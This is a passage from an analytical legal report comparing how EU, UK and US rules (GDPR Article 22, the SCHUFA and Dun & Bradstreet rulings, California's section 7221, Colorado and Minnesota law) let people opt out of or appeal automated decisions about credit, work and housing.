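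| Ground for the automated decision | If the person does nothing | What she can do about the result |
|---|---|---|
| None of the exceptions | Software alone may not decide | Complain to the regulator or sue |
| Contract | Software may decide | Obtain human intervention, state her view, contest |
| Authorising law | Software may decide | Use the safeguards in that law |
| Explicit consent | Software alone may not decide | Obtain human intervention, state her view, contest |

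A person can therefore count on avoiding the software only when no exception applies or when the organisation needs her consent. Under the contract exception, she can't opt out beforehand, but she can contest the decision afterwards.

### A ban, or a right that people must use

The table assumes that the first paragraph binds organisations whether or not anyone objects, a reading that lawyers disputed for years. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) pointed out that the wording could be read as either a prohibition or a right to object.

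The wording of Article 22 supports reading it as a right to object rather than a ban. It speaks of a "right", it stands in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, and its section heading mentions the right to object. The same lawmakers wrote explicit bans elsewhere. In Article 9 they prohibited the processing of sensitive data, and in the parallel directive for police and criminal justice they told member states to prohibit certain automated decisions. Tosoni (2021), in *The right to object to automated individual decisions*, concluded that people have to exercise the right.

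The provision seems better read as a ban than as a right to object, because a right to object would leave the consent exception with almost no purpose. Organisations that could automate decisions until somebody objected would have no reason to seek explicit consent. The Working Party also relied on a recital under which such decisions "should be allowed" in the three listed cases, which suggests that they are not allowed in others.

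If Article 22 is read as a right to object, someone who takes no action may lose both the human decision and the right to contest, because Article 22(3) grants a right to contest only for decisions that rely on contract or consent. If the article is a ban, a regulator can check whether the lender has an exception without waiting for a complaint.

In the simple model, the difference between an opt-out and a ban could be large. In the starting case, the opt-out prevented 1.2 wrongful refusals per 1,000 eligible people, whereas a ban that sent all 1,000 files to underwriters would prevent 60. If the software made fewer errors than the underwriters, the same ban would cause 20 additional wrongful refusals. A ban protects people who do nothing, but it also denies them the software's decisions when those are better. In practice, a lender would probably claim the contract exception long before either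 result occurred.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a position on the dispute in December 2023, in a case about credit scores (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the erasure of entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that only its customers made the decisions.

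The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and it asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The Court held that it is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

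The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA does know, but it would have had no obligations to OQ under Article 22. As part of this reasoning, the Court described the first paragraph as "a prohibition in principle" and added that an organisation can infringe it even if the individual doesn't invoke it. National courts follow the Court's interpretation of EU law, so in practice the paragraph is now read as a ban.

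A scoring agency now needs an exception of its own, and the contract exception is a poor fit because loan applicants have no contract with the agency. But the article refers to a contract with "a" data controller (an organisation that decides how to use personal data), so an agency could argue that the applicant's contract with the bank is enough. The Wiesbaden court thought the only law that could authorise the scoring was a section of the German data protection act, and it doubted whether that section was compatible with the GDPR. The Court of Justice replied that if it was incompatible, SCHUFA would automatically be breaching the ban. The German government proposed a new provision on scoring in 2024, but parliament's term ended before it became law.

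The word "strongly" is an obvious weak point in the ruling. A lender that combines the score with its own checks can claim not to draw strongly on the score, and an applicant has little means of proving otherwise. The ban applies even if nobody invokes it, but it still has to be enforced, and it took OQ more than five years to get from a complaint in 2018 to the judgment.

Marta's lender calculates its own score, so the ruling affects her mainly by confirming the ban. But if an agency had used the stranger's phone bill to produce a score that her lender relied on heavily, she could contest the score with the agency. A correction by the agency would help her with every lender that buys its scores.

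### What contesting obliges an organisation to do

The GDPR includes a right to contest but doesn't specify what an organisation must do when someone uses it. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, compared it to a right of appeal, which arguably requires the organisation to consider the merits and give reasons. On the narrowest reading of the right, the lender could listen to Marta, confirm the refusal and close the file.

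In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) noted that the regulation does not settle whether people use the three safeguards together or separately. They also described three forms a new decision could take, if the organisation has to make one. A person could decide without the software, a person could decide after considering the software's assessment and the applicant's objections, or the software could decide again after a person had checked the data and the process.

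If an underwriter decides Marta's application afresh, contesting has given her a late opt-out. The new decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply to it. If the lender instead deletes the phone bill and reruns the software, she scores 0.94 and gets her loan. But rerunning the software does not help an applicant whose best evidence is a new job contract that the software has no field for.

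It is therefore hard to accept that a lender need only offer the last model. The Working Party wanted the reviewer to assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds, so somebody has to weigh the job contract. Lawmakers were more definite in the Digital Services Act, which bars online platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

Bayamlıoğlu (2022), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, treats contest as the central remedy in Article 22 and derives the organisation's transparency duties from it. On this approach, how much information Marta can demand depends on what she needs to dispute the decision. The approach focuses on whether the lender can justify the refusal, which is more useful to her than a conversation with an underwriter.

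Whichever reading is right, the regulation has no general test for when a challenger should win. The closest it comes is the separate duty to keep personal data accurate, and the right to have errors corrected. That duty helps Marta with the phone bill, but it may not help with her job contract or the argument that other models would have approved her.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

Contesting a score requires some idea of how the organisation produced it. The Court of Justice dealt with this in February 2025 (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. The company that made the assessment is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

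CK asked for information about the logic behind the assessment. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that fall under Article 22. In 2019 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court found that the company had failed to give it. CK then asked the Vienna city authorities to enforce that finding, but they refused, saying the company had already told her enough. She appealed to a Vienna court, which referred several questions to the Court of Justice.

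The Court held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or describing every step in detail, would not meet this requirement. The Court connected the entitlement to Article 22, reasoning that people who don't understand a decision can't effectively state their view of it or contest it. This largely ended the argument that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had started in 2017 over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

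A company can't refuse the request merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the allegedly protected information to the regulator or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a general rule, exclude access whenever it would reveal a business secret. CK therefore depends on an official to weigh her interests using material she can't read, which is better than a flat refusal but slow.

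The Court suggested that a company might explain enough by telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation could leave Marta unaware of the phone bill. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which can fill that gap. An applicant who wants to contest a score should therefore ask for both the explanation and the copy.

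Regulators enforce these duties. In 2025 the Hamburg data protection commissioner fined a financial company about €492,000. Its software had refused credit cards to several applicants with good credit records, and the company had not adequately explained the refusals when they asked.

### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to make EU digital law cheaper to comply with. The new text would have replaced the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three existing cases. It would also have let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision.

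EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". This objection seems too strong for the opening words. A rule that software may decide "only where" certain conditions hold binds organisations without anyone invoking it, and it expresses a ban more plainly than the present text. The Commission's wording would also have removed the main textual argument for treating Article 22 as a right to object. But it would have taken away the individual right that people can cite.

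The change to the contract exception matters more. At present, a lender with idle underwriters struggles to show that full automation is necessary. Under the proposal, having those underwriters would not matter. The Commission kept one limit in the accompanying recital 38, under which an organisation with "several equally effective automated processing solutions" should choose the less intrusive one. Organisations would therefore compare automated systems only with each other, not with decisions made by people. The exception would be easier to use, but the three safeguards would still apply, so more people would have to rely on contesting decisions.

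The governments of the member states negotiate in the Council of the EU under a presidency that rotates every six months, and their position has shifted more than once. The first draft on this part of the package, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dates from 20 February. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the presidency deleted both the rewrite and recital 38. This would have left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi welcomed the deletion and advised against reopening the subject.

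Within three months, the presidency of the Council of the European Union presented a text, dated 21 May 2026, that again included an amendment to Article 22 and a version of recital 38. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that the recital now specified people's right not to be subject to automated processing, except under certain conditions. A draft negotiating position of 22 June, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), based the article on the same right.

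| Version | Starting point | Contract exception |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR in force | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | Automation must be necessary, and a workable human alternative counts against it |
| Commission, November 2025 | Solely automated decisions allowed only in three cases | Available even if a person could decide |
| Council presidency, February 2026 | No change to the GDPR | No change to the GDPR |
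| Council presidency, May and June 2026 | The right restored, with three exceptions | Recital 38 appears to keep the Commission's approach |

The spring drafts thus restored the wording of the right but seem to have kept the easier exception. Marta would gain little from this, because her lender would rely on the contract under either version. The restored wording would affect her only if the lender could not rely on the contract.

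The governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes their decisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. The June draft is therefore the best available guide to the Council's wording on Article 22, though the governments may have changed it before October.

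The European Parliament may take a more protective line. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft. Negotiations between the institutions can't begin until Parliament has a position, and Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported on 25 October that it had none. National leaders had asked in March for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, which now looks very ambitious. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree.

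Another part of the package could make decisions harder to contest without changing Article 22. Organisations may already refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to let them also refuse access requests from people who use the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also proposed lowering the burden of proving that a request is excessive, and would have treated very broad requests as excessive. A lender could easily raise these objections against an applicant who asks for her whole file because she wants to overturn a loan refusal.

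In February the presidency narrowed the ground for refusal to cases where the organisation can demonstrate an abusive intention. EDRi still wanted the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory. As an example of abuse, Recital 35 of the June draft gives a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". That could be read to cover people preparing a lawsuit, who have some of the best reasons to ask. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, access requests are the main way people get the material they need to contest a score, so a lender's power to refuse those requests directly affects appeals.

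### The UK's permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with four new ones, Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They go well beyond the Commission's proposal for the EU.

For ordinary personal data, the Act drops the list of three exceptions. An organisation may make significant decisions by software alone on almost any legal ground for using the data, including its own legitimate interests. It can't rely on a new ground called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime. If Marta's lender operated in Britain, it would not have to show that automation was necessary for her loan or ask for her explicit consent.

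The old restriction still applies to sensitive data. An organisation that wants software alone to use health data in a significant decision needs the person's explicit consent. Otherwise, the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The Act therefore lifts the restriction, subject to safeguards, for most automated decisions about credit, work and housing, but many decisions about health remain under something close to the old rule.

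The safeguards themselves cover more decisions than before. For every significant decision that software alone makes with personal data, an organisation must:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let her make representations;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest it.

Under the EU text, the equivalent duties apply only to the contract and consent exceptions. A British applicant has a more general right to contest a decision than a Spanish one, but a much weaker claim to avoid the software. British law comes close to substituting contest for opting out, since a lender that provides an appeal has no general duty to let people opt out.

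The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result. But ministers can make regulations on which cases count as having meaningful human involvement, so they could move whole groups of decisions outside the safeguards or bring others inside. Despite the reform, the European Commission renewed its decision in December 2025 that UK law protects personal data adequately, which lets companies keep sending data there freely.

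How much the British right to contest protects people depends largely on how many use it. In the simple model, appeals corrected few wrongful refusals mainly because few people appealed. Good notices and easy procedures therefore matter more under a law that relies on contest alone than under one that also requires organisations to justify automation in advance.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Neither the EU nor the UK version of Article 22 covers decisions in which a person had a meaningful part. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further and covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system, even if an employee weighed the output first. The act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment and access to essential public benefits.

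The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it, but she can't use Article 86 to demand a new decision. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling its main use is for decisions that a person made with a machine's help. If an underwriter had really weighed Marta's score before refusing her, Article 22 would no longer protect her, but she could ask under Article 86 what part the score had played.

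It is less clear than it should be when she could first do so. The AI Act's general application date, which covers Article 86, was 2 August 2026. A separate regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. In the Commission's proposal, the delay covered the sections of the AI Act that classify systems as high-risk and set duties for the companies that build and use them. Article 86 is outside those sections, so on its face it has applied since August.

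A lender could answer that no credit scoring system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 could not cover one before December 2027. If a court agreed, applicants whose files a person had meaningfully considered would have to wait until then for an explanation under the AI Act. They could still ask for a copy of their data under the GDPR, because that right doesn't depend on how the lender made its decision.

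## American rules that let an appeal replace an opt-out

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so people's rights depend on where they live, who makes the decision and what it concerns. In California, section 7221 of the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) lets a company offer an appeal in place of an opt-out. The state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), wrote the regulations. The state's privacy statute required it to write rules on access and opt-out rights but did not mention appeals, which the agency added itself.

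The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They apply to for-profit companies above a certain size, and government agencies and many nonprofits are exempt.

### How section 7221 works

A company has duties under the section only if it uses automated technology to make a "significant decision", meaning one that provides or denies lending, housing, education, work or health care. Advertising does not count, and neither does renting out a home based only on whether it is vacant and whether the tenant has paid.

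Lending is on the list, but the statute exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers. An ordinary loan application like Marta's would therefore fall largely outside the rules, and she would have to rely on federal credit law. California's rules matter more for workers. Suppose Marta delivers parcels as a contractor for a large company in Los Angeles, and its software ends her contract because the company has recorded another Marta Ruiz's missed deliveries as hers.

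The company must give the person a notice beforehand that explains how to opt out or, if the company relies on the appeal exception, how to appeal. If it relies on any other exception, it must name that exception.

The rules make opting out easy. The link must state what the person is opting out of, and a cookie banner is not enough. The company can't make Marta open an account or prove her identity, although it may refuse a request if it has documented grounds for thinking the request is fraudulent. If she opts out before the software processes her data, the company must not start processing it. If she opts out later, the company has 15 business days to stop and must tell its contractors to stop too. It may not retaliate against her, and it must wait 12 months before asking her to change her mind.

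Opting out may not keep the software away from Marta's file entirely. The rules cover only software that decides without human involvement, so the company could argue that the software may still score her and a manager may look at the score, as long as the manager really weighs it.

A company that prefers to offer an appeal must appoint a human reviewer who meets three requirements. The reviewer must:

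- know how to interpret and use the output of the software that made the decision;
- review and analyse that output and any other information relevant to changing the decision;
- have the authority to change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The reviewer must consider whatever Marta sends to support her appeal, and may consult other sources. The company must explain the procedure clearly and keep the number of steps small. It has 10 business days to confirm receipt of the appeal and 45 calendar days to answer, or 90 if it tells her why it needs longer. Unlike someone opting out, she must verify her identity, and the company may deny the appeal if it can't verify it within 45 days.

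These requirements are stricter than the GDPR's bare right to contest, which doesn't describe the reviewer. But section 7221 doesn't specify when an appeal should succeed or require the reviewer to be independent of the people who run the software. It also doesn't suspend the decision during the appeal, so Marta could be without work for three months and then lose.

She would also need evidence. The regulations let her ask how the software processed her data and what output it produced, but the company can leave out trade secrets and has the same 45 to 90 days to reply. If she waited for that reply before appealing, the process could take 180 days. It would be safer to file both requests at once and send the reviewer anything new when it arrives.

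She could also ask the company to correct the delivery record. A person's word that data are wrong may be enough when the company did not create the data and has no documents to support them. Here the company created the record, so it can refuse if it concludes that the record is more likely right than wrong. Location data from Marta's phone could support her request.

### Why the agency accepted the swap

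In November 2024 the CPPA published the first draft of the rules with an *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), which briefly justified the appeal exception. The agency argued that the exception would show companies how to build human review into automated decisions and give them "flexibility regarding how to address consumers' concerns". More generally, it cited its instructions from voters, who had approved the privacy law in 2020 and wanted stronger privacy with attention to the effect on business.

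This suggests that replacing an opt-out with an appeal is convenient for companies, but not that it protects people equally well. In explaining the exception, the agency did not compare how many people each safeguard would help. It could have made a better argument from research it cited elsewhere in the same document, which found that cognitive biases can make consumers poor judges of risk. Poor judgment of risk matters more for an opt-out than for an appeal, because people deciding whether to opt out have to predict what will happen. The agency used the research to support more transparency and control, but did not connect it with the choice between the two safeguards.

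The draft limited when an appeal could replace an opt-out. Its opt-out applied to more than decisions, including profiling for behavioural advertising and the use of personal data to train automated systems. An early CPPA fact sheet lists no exceptions to the opt-out for either use. This made sense, because someone whose data trained a model has no decision to appeal. The final rules dropped the opt-outs for both uses, which were the ones an appeal could not have replaced.

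### What changed between the drafts

The CPPA took comments on the first draft until 19 February 2025, published a revised text on 9 May, and adopted it on 24 July without further substantive changes. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains each revision, most often by saying that the change would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules |
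|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Software that replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decisions | Only software that decides without human involvement |
| Decisions covered | Also insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services | These three removed |
| Other uses covered | Extensive profiling and training | Removed |
| Exception for security and fraud prevention | Available for some kinds of profiling | Removed as unnecessary |
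| Exceptions for hiring and for allocating work and pay | Use must be necessary; company must evaluate the software and adopt safeguards | Software must work for the company's purpose and not unlawfully discriminate |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Within 15 business days, with instructions for any appeal | Removed |

The agency tightened the rules in a few places. It specified the reviewer's qualifications in the text and, at commenters' suggestion, required companies to tell people how they would make decisions about anyone who opts out. It also dropped the exception for security and fraud prevention, reasoning that companies could use the appeal exception and reject opt-out requests that looked fraudulent.

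Removing the notice after an adverse decision weakened the appeal most. In 2024 the agency had justified this notice with the example of a worker whose employer dismisses her two years after she received the first notice. In 2025, to reduce the number of notices, it deleted the requirement, saying that people would still learn about their rights from the earlier one. Its own example shows why the earlier notice may not be enough. Marta might have read about the appeal among other documents when she signed up, and forgotten it by the time the company ended her contract.

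With the simple model's illustrative starting figures, an appeal reverses more wrongful refusals than an opt-out prevents if more than 40% of the people wrongly refused receive usable notice. Exceeding 40% is easy for a lender that sends reasons with each refusal, but it might not be for an employer that gave its only notice two years earlier.

### What businesses and consumer groups objected to

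CalChamber (2025), the state's main business lobby, argued that the agency was turning a limited privacy law into broad AI regulation and inventing opt-out rights that were not in the statute. It wanted any opt-out to apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement.

In its replies to comments on the revised text, the California Privacy Protection Agency rejected the argument that it could regulate only "solely" automated decisions, because the statute tells it to regulate companies' use of automated decision-making technology without that restriction. It still chose to cover only decisions made without human involvement, which it described as a higher-risk use, bringing the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions.

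Some businesses then complained that "human involvement" was too vague. They said a reviewer might never be able to read everything "relevant", so the rule should refer to "necessary" information or let a company rely on its own protocol. Others asked the agency to exempt the search-term software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants. The agency refused both requests, replying that reviewers need not examine all information and that the rule should cover search software if it makes a significant decision with nobody involved.

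Consumer and worker advocates worried instead that the rules would cover too little. In a comment for the organisation Consumer Reports, Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025) described Californians as subject to high-stakes decisions made "with the help of" software, a much wider category than the one the California Privacy Protection Agency ended up regulating. After the revision, several commenters told the agency that the new definitions were so narrow that they would be meaningless to many people. They predicted that companies would avoid the rules by adding token human involvement, as they said employers had done under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

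In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers covered by the New York law and found that only 18 had published an audit. Some of the others may not have used the kind of software the law regulates, but the researchers could not tell which, because each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law. California's definition has the same weakness.

Commenters also asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, citing people's tendency to defer to machines. The agency did not change the text but replied that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". That reply could help in enforcement. If a manager confirmed 240 dismissals in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, the company would struggle to argue that the manager had analysed the outputs.

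### How both safeguards can disappear

A company with real human involvement in every decision owes people no notice, no opt-out and no appeal under these rules. This is defensible if the involvement is genuine, since everyone gets the human judgement that others would have to ask for. The person deciding must understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to decide, which is almost the same test that applies to reviewers on appeal. But the manager who makes the original decision doesn't have to hear from the person affected. Even a careful manager would find a consistent record of missed deliveries in Marta's file, and only Marta could say that they were not hers.

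Cost will influence which route companies take. If a company makes 1,000 decisions and 2% of people opt out, staff must decide 20 cases. With an appeal, they may review fewer. Genuine human involvement means examining all 1,000, while a token check costs very little. Token checks are also hard to detect. A company that considers itself outside the rules doesn't send a notice, so the people affected may never learn that software was involved. The agency says companies cannot certify themselves out of the rules, and anyone can file a sworn complaint with it, but someone first has to suspect a violation.

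A company can use software to decide on hiring or admission to an educational programme, with no human taking part, and owe neither an opt-out nor an appeal. This exception applies only if the company uses the software solely to assess how well the person would perform, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software used solely to allocate work or set pay.

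The agency justified the hiring exception by saying that an opt-out may not be feasible, for example when a company is filling jobs on the same day. That is a fair reason not to require an opt-out, but it doesn't explain why there should be no appeal afterwards. A warehouse that needs 50 people by noon can't wait for a manager to interview everyone who opts out, but it could let a rejected applicant appeal the next day. The applicant would have missed that shift but could get a wrong record corrected before the next one.

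The exception leaves applicants like Kyle Behm, who failed personality tests because of his bipolar disorder, without help. An employer could say that the test measures only his ability to do the job. The 2024 draft would have required the employer to evaluate the test and adopt policies and training to keep it accurate and fair. The final rules require only that the test work and not discriminate unlawfully, and no one has to check this before the employer uses the exception. Behm would still get a notice naming the exception and could ask how the software had processed his data. He could also sue for discrimination, a much heavier burden than an appeal.

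As a contractor, Marta would have different rights depending on the decision. Using software to choose which parcels she gets is not a significant decision, because the agency counts the allocation of work as significant only for employees. Using it to set her pay per delivery is a significant decision, but the exception for pay removes both the opt-out and the appeal. Ending her contract is also a significant decision, and no such exception applies, so the company must offer her an opt-out or an appeal. The same applies to promotion, demotion and suspension.

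### Colorado's human review

Colorado took a different approach in SB 24-205, a broad AI act passed in May 2024. It would have let people correct wrong data and appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. It would also have placed wider duties on companies, including reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and its duties apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as California's.

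According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the new act covers technology whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if the output only guides or assists the person deciding. Human sign-off alone therefore doesn't exempt a decision from the act, though it might exempt one from California's rules. But much will depend on how the attorney general and courts interpret "materially". The act also covers insurance and public benefits, which California's rules leave out.

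People get notice when they first interact with the software. If the outcome is adverse, the company must describe the software's role in plain language within 30 days, and the person can then use their rights to correction and human review. Colorado kept the kind of notice that California removed, and it gives job applicants a review where California gives them none. But a business owes the review only where it is commercially reasonable. This could weaken the right considerably, since a company that rejects thousands of applicants a week may say that reviewing them is not commercially reasonable.

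The state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 that clarify what companies must disclose after an adverse outcome. These rules will affect how many people appeal, because someone who learns only that software "played a role" has little to contest. The General Assembly's summary mentions no required rules on what makes human review meaningful. The attorney general alone enforces the act, and people can't sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible. Someone who never gets her review would therefore depend on the attorney general to act, and the company could then avoid a penalty by providing the review late.

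SB 26-189 contains no opt-out of its own, but an older law does. The Colorado Privacy Act, in force since July 2023, lets people opt out of profiling that feeds into decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The attorney general's rules under that act sort such profiling by how much a human does:

- If software decides alone, the company must honour the opt-out.
- If a person looks at the result without really engaging with it, the company must still honour the opt-out.
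- If a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and can change the result, the company may refuse the opt-out, but it has to explain the logic, the human's role and how to correct the data.

Colorado handles token human review better than California does, because a superficial check doesn't remove the right to opt out, and people still get an explanation when a human is genuinely involved. But the Colorado Privacy Act doesn't protect people as workers or job applicants, and it exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy law. For hiring and most lending, Colorado therefore offers only the appeal. Where both laws apply, as they may for some decisions by landlords, a person can opt out beforehand or ask for a review afterwards.

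### Federal agencies before and after April 2025

The federal government has tried two of these designs on its own agencies in quick succession. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies work, issued memorandum M-24-10. It required agencies using AI that affected people's rights to notify those the AI harmed and give them timely human consideration and a possible remedy. Agencies also had to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable and lawful.

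Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud or cybersecurity incidents or to investigate crimes, presumably because guilty people would use it. They could also waive the opt-out if a human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency. The fairness waiver addresses Lobel's worry that people who avoid the software expose themselves to worse decisions. An agency that dropped the opt-out for any of these reasons still had to give people human consideration afterwards, where practicable.

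The White House announcement gave an example of each safeguard. Air travellers could refuse facial recognition at security checks without losing their place in the queue, and people harmed by fraud detection in government services could seek a remedy. An appeal would be almost useless to a traveller who misses a flight or doesn't want a machine to scan her face, but it is the safeguard that someone wrongly accused of fraud needs.

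In April 2025 the new administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which aimed to remove barriers to the government's use of AI. It kept human review and the chance to appeal for "high-impact" uses, meaning those where AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. A use can qualify even if a person oversees the decision, so agencies can't avoid these requirements just by adding a reviewer. But M-25-21 dropped the opt-out from the list of minimum practices, along with the separate duty to notify people the AI has harmed. Agencies may still provide either voluntarily.

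This is not substitution in the Californian sense, because an agency gains nothing by providing a better appeal. It must provide an appeal anyway, and there is no longer an opt-out requirement for the appeal to replace.

### Minnesota keeps both

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, which took effect in July 2025, lets people opt out of profiling that feeds into automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It also lets anyone profiled for such a decision question the outcome, and neither right replaces the other. The person can learn the reason for the decision and review the personal data the company used. Where feasible, the company must also tell her what she could have done, or could do next time, to get a different outcome.

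If the data were wrong, she can have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. Colorado and California treat correction and reconsideration as separate requests, whereas in Minnesota correction leads to reconsideration. Minnesota's rule would directly solve the problem of the stranger's phone bill or missed deliveries. It would help much less if someone's data are accurate but their best evidence is new, such as a job contract, because the duty to re-evaluate applies to inaccurate data. The statute also does not expressly require a human to do the re-evaluation.

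Minnesota's privacy law is generous in keeping both rights, but it covers fewer people than it seems to. Like Colorado's, it leaves out workers and job applicants, and it exempts banks and data under federal financial privacy law. A Minnesotan whom software rejects for a job therefore has no right to opt out or to contest the decision under this law.

### When the swap leaves people no worse off

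In the simple model's starting case, the appeal does better overall than the opt-out. A regulator who looked only at the overall result could let an appeal replace the opt-out whenever appeals reverse at least 1% of wrongful refusals.

The people who would have opted out need a far better appeal than that. In the model there are 20 of them, and underwriters wrongly refuse 1.2. If the company withdraws the opt-out, software wrongly refuses 2.4. If every wrongly refused person who gets usable notice appeals and half of them succeed, appeals reverse 1.08 refusals and leave 1.32, slightly more than before. For this group to be no worse off, appeals would have to reverse at least half of its wrongful refusals, fifty times the share that is enough overall. The swap can therefore reduce total errors while harming the people who would have opted out.

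Besides the conditions on notice and success rates, an appeal must meet others to be a good substitute for an opt-out. The reviewer must consider new evidence as well as check the software's work, and must answer before the decision does lasting harm. A company could prevent such harm by suspending a dismissal while the appeal is pending, though California doesn't require this. Finally, the person must be objecting to the result, rather than to the use of software or of her data.

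The four designs below differ in what they leave people with, and the same state can appear under more than one of them.

| Design | Where it applies | Reason regulators gave | When people are no worse off than with an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal replaces opt-out | California, for covered decisions on housing, health care, dismissal and some lending | Flexibility for companies in how they address people's concerns | Notice comes with the decision, the reviewer can decide afresh, the answer comes in time, and the person objects only to the result |
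| Appeal only | Colorado, for hiring and most lending; federal agencies since April 2025 | For federal agencies, fewer barriers to using AI | The same conditions, but the law must guarantee the appeal without broad exceptions for cost |
| Both | Minnesota; Colorado where its two laws overlap; federal agencies under the 2024 memorandum | For federal agencies in 2024, people may expect a human alternative or lose access without one | Always, provided that staff have time for opt-outs as well as appeals |
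| Neither | California, for hiring, work allocation and pay, and for any decision with human involvement | Opt-outs may be infeasible in same-day hiring; decisions with human involvement carry less risk | A person with enough time really decides each case and hears from the individual, or the software makes no more errors than people would |

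## Records of credit disputes and health insurance appeals

State privacy laws exempt most lending, so Americans who want a loan depend mainly on federal statutes from the 1970s. These entitle a refused applicant to reasons, a copy of her credit file and a way to correct it, but not to have a person decide instead of a scoring system. Similarly, patients can appeal a denied health insurance claim but can't choose who or what makes the first decision. Both systems have run long enough to show how many people contest decisions and what they gain by doing so.

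### What a refused applicant receives

Two statutes require lenders to send notices, which lenders often combine in one letter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the second option, the lender has to give the reasons only if she asks within 60 days, and it then has 30 days to answer (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

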